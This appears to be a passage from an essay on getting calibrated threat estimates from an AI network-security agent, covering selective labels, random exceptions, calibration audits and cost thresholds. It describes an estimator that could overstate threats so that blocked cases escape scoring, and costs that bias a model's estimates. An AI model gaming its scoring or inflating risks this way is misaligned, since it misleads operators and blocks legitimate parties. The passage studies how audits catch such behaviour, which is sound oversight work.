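Advisers may have interests that nobody can remove. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so is tempted to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The gain cancels out, so only accuracy affects the total. If the mayor doesn't know exactly what the forecaster stands to gain, the payment can only limit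 how far the forecast strays and how much harm it does. Designers of an AI agent can write its reward, but they may not know what goals earlier training has given it.

The mayor could instead reward the forecaster for good results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. They prove that if a payment scheme keeps the recommendation honest, it can reward the expert for revealing how good the action is on average, but not for revealing how likely each outcome is. A network operator using such a scheme might learn that letting a party through has an expected loss of 0.95, but not whether that reflects a 5% chance of losing 19 or a 1% chance of losing 95. Adding a reward for predicting the outcome would distort the recommendation, because the expert would then recommend an action that is sure to go badly over a good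 one whose result is hard to predict.

### When blocking hides the evidence

Even a separately scored estimator needs outcomes to learn from, and the agent's decisions determine which outcomes the operator sees. When the agent blocks a party, it prevents any attack, and the operator may never learn whether one was coming. The accurate agent blocks all 550 parties that ask for credentials, and these are the parties for which accurate estimates matter most.

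Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, where a "label" is the known outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), uses the example of bail. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if the judge releases them, and those released are not a random sample. Lending has the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports findings that testing a lending algorithm on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of its accuracy for all applicants.

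Suppose a software update makes harmless parties ask for credentials 25% of the time instead of 5%. Only about 2% of the parties that ask are now hostile, so the agent should let them through. If it keeps its old estimate of 10% and blocks them, it loses 3,330 per 10,000 parties, compared with 1,900 if it lets everyone through. The agent could notice that more parties are asking, but it couldn't tell from the log whether the additional ones were harmless.

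Underestimates of a threat tend to be corrected, because the agent lets hostile parties through and their attacks provide evidence. When the agent overestimates a threat, it blocks the parties that could have proved it wrong, so the error can persist. An agent that starts with accurate estimates and a low threshold for blocking can therefore come to exaggerate threats, even though nobody designed it to.

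More data of the same kind doesn't help. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, 2019) simulated a bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first lends only to applicants above a cut-off credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, and then trains a model on their repayments. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting lending decisions were practically useless, even with 10,000 sampled applicants. The researchers also proved that a bank that starts out too strict can stay too strict forever if its model changes only after a mistake on an applicant the bank accepted.

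Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes two types of loan applicant, all of whom would repay. The model is so simple that it can rate one type higher only by rating the other lower, and it accepts only the type that makes up 10% of applicants. Retraining on their repayments alone pushes their rating as high as the model's settings allow, and the rating of the other 90% as low as they allow. If the same model had been trained on every applicant's outcome, it would have rated both types equally.

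Kilbertus and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that prediction and decision can be fully separated, because the decision rule determines the data that the predictor learns from. The decision rule does have this effect, but the operator can still estimate threats without factoring in how harmful each kind of error would be, as long as there is some chance of learning the outcome for every kind of party.

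### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is for the operator to let through a few parties, chosen at random, that the agent would otherwise block. The operator could do this for 2% of them and count each result 50 times to account for those still blocked. With 550 such parties, that would mean 11 exceptions. Each would raise the expected loss from 0.90 to 1.90, adding 11 in all to a total loss of 1,350.

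Exceptions add much more to the expected loss when the party is more dangerous. If $p$ is the probability of hostility, each exception adds $20p-1$, which is 1 at a probability of 10% but 15 at 80%. The operator can make fewer exceptions for very suspicious parties, provided that the chance of an exception never falls to zero and the agent logs that chance. Kilbertus and colleagues warn, however, that very small chances make the results noisy, because a few cases then count heavily. For lending, they suggest always accepting the applicants the model approves and randomising only among the others.

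Some exceptions are unacceptable no matter how rare they are. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that few people would want a court to release defendants by coin toss. Attackers can also exploit exceptions. An attacker who can reconnect freely, with a new 2% chance of being let in each time, has a 64% chance of getting in within 50 attempts. The operator should therefore make one random choice per party, and could send the exceptions to a decoy machine that holds nothing valuable.

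Random exceptions also remove an incentive to overstate threats. Suppose training scores the estimator's forecasts only for parties that the agent lets through. For a party with a 1% chance of being hostile, an honest report has an expected squared penalty of 0.0099, but a report of 6% gets the party blocked and has no penalty. If the agent instead lets through a random 2% of the parties it would otherwise block, and each of these counts 50 times, reporting 6% has an expected penalty of 0.0124, which is worse than the honest report's. This matters mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent can raise its reward by influencing which cases count. It can't do that in ordinary training on a fixed set of past cases.

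Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give a similar example with human experts. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy and will reward an expert for improving the existing forecast for whichever it chooses. The expert thinks wind is the better investment and agrees with its existing forecast, but thinks the solar forecast is far too optimistic. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. By claiming that wind has no chance, the expert can steer the company to solar and collect a reward for correcting that forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly the expert's best policy only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, which means sometimes choosing an action with a worse forecast.

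*Later investigation* can check the agent's estimates without letting any blocked party in. An analyst could examine a random sample of blocked parties, tracing who ran them and what they did elsewhere. If the agent put a party's chance of being a threat at 10%, investigating is better than letting it in as an exception only if the investigation costs less than the loss from one false alarm. At 80%, investigating is better at up to 15 times that amount. The analyst shouldn't see the agent's estimate beforehand, since it could influence the verdict. Some cases will remain unclear, because a blocked party may have left few traces of its intentions.

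*Outside data* can fill some of the gaps. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that one person might have accepted a case that another rejected. Similarly, a network with a looser policy may have let through the kind of party that this agent blocks. The comparison is sound only if the two networks attract similar parties, and attackers may prefer the looser one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) would use other forecasters' reports in place of unseen outcomes. Both methods are less risky than random exceptions, but neither can detect an exaggeration that all the experts or forecasters share.

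If no outcomes are available, the operator may still know the lowest and highest plausible probabilities that a blocked party is hostile. Valdrighi and colleagues train on the outcomes they have and use such a range to set a near-worst-case penalty for the rest. In their lending experiments, this did almost as well as having every outcome. For threat estimates, the range is more informative than the number this penalty produces. If the probability is known only to be between 2% and 20%, a flexible model would learn to report about 13%. If nothing is known, it would report 50%, which is far too high when threats are rare.

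All these methods work better if the agent logs all the information it used in each decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may act on information that never enters the record. Released and detained defendants who look alike on paper may then differ, which makes it hard to learn about one group from the other. A program can avoid this problem because all its inputs can be logged.

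### Three audits

D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system usually come from the decision system it is meant to improve. Auditors of the network agent should therefore arrange exceptions or investigations before they need the results.

To check calibration, auditors group parties into bands by estimated probability of hostility and compare each band's average estimate with the share that proved hostile. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that wide bands hide errors and narrow ones contain too few cases. A sensible compromise is to put the boundaries at the thresholds in the cost table, so that no band mixes parties the agent should treat differently.

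To measure the true frequency of hostility in a band of threat estimates to within a quarter of its value, with 95% confidence, auditors need enough cases to include roughly 60 hostile parties, however rare such parties are.

| True frequency in the band | Outcomes needed | Hostile parties among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550 | 55 |
| 1% | 6,100 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 61,000 | 61 |

At 11 exceptions per 10,000 parties, checking the 10% band this precisely would take 500,000 parties. Gross exaggeration is much easier to detect. If ten parties each had a 68% chance of being hostile, four or more would turn out hostile 98% of the time. If the true chance were 10%, that would happen only 1% of the time. So a single round of 11 exceptions would probably expose the inflating agent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also assumes that audits of human experts are more likely to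 catch larger misreports, and it adds a penalty for failing an audit.

Estimates in a band can be right on average only because their errors cancel out, so auditors should repeat the check separately for groups that matter, such as new and long-standing parties. Each group needs about 60 hostile cases of its own.

Auditors can adapt the test proposed earlier for language models by showing the agent the same record several times and changing only the stated costs. The agent's probability estimate should stay the same, while its action should change when the new costs move the action threshold past that estimate. An estimator that never receives the costs will pass automatically, but a language model that reads them in its prompt may not.

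If a language model's answers to the same prompt typically differ by 15 points, auditors need about 340 matched pairs to measure an average shift to within 2 points. This audit doesn't require outcome data, so it also works for blocked parties, but it can't detect a constant exaggeration.

**Comparing estimates across tasks.** The agent should assign the same probability that a party is a threat when deciding whether to block it, slow its connection or end its contract. If the blocking log contains 68% and the connection log 31%, the odds differ by a factor of about 4.75. This matches the ratio of the two tasks' cost asymmetries, 19 and 4, so the costs have almost certainly influenced the estimates.

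Having several tasks with different thresholds also helps to recover outcomes. A party with a threat estimate of 10% can't use the sensitive machine, but it keeps its ordinary connection, because the threshold for slowing that connection is 20%. Its behavior on that connection is evidence about whether the 10% estimate was right, although a careful attacker might behave well until it reached something valuable.

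### Rare threats, disputed costs and bad thresholds

Some threats are too rare for these methods to work well. If a kind of attack has happened only twice, nobody can check whether its probability is 0.1% or 0.01%. Inflating the estimate doesn't help, because it is already unreliable. But deciding how to act may take less evidence than estimating the probability precisely. If 59 similar parties in a row prove harmless, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them are hostile, which is enough to justify letting them through. For a catastrophic attack, with a threshold of perhaps one in a million, no realistic number of observations would be enough. The estimate then has to come from an understanding of how such attacks happen, and the agent should report it as a range.

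The costs may be unknown or disputed as well. Perez-Lebel and colleagues acknowledge that assigning values to outcomes is a task in itself. A cost table can make the costs look more settled than they are. But training on weighted errors or asymmetric rewards also requires numbers for the costs, and fewer people will see them there. With a table, two departments can agree that a party has a 10% chance of being hostile while they argue about how bad an intrusion would be. They may not need to agree on an exact cost. In the original example, any cost ratio between 9 and 209 leads to the same decisions, because no parties have probabilities between 0.5% and 10%.

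A separate threshold is also easy to set badly. If an engineer types 0.05 into a field that expects a percentage, the threshold becomes 0.05%, and the agent blocks all 10,000 parties and loses 9,900. Someone who wants to disable the agent's caution also needs to change only one number. Caution learned in training is harder to remove by accident or in secret, which is an advantage of building it into the model, but ordinary precautions can reduce the risk of using a separate threshold. The software can calculate the threshold from the losses from each kind of error, so that nobody types it in, and a second person can approve any change. The operator can also test the new threshold on last week's traffic before using it, and would see that it blocked everyone.
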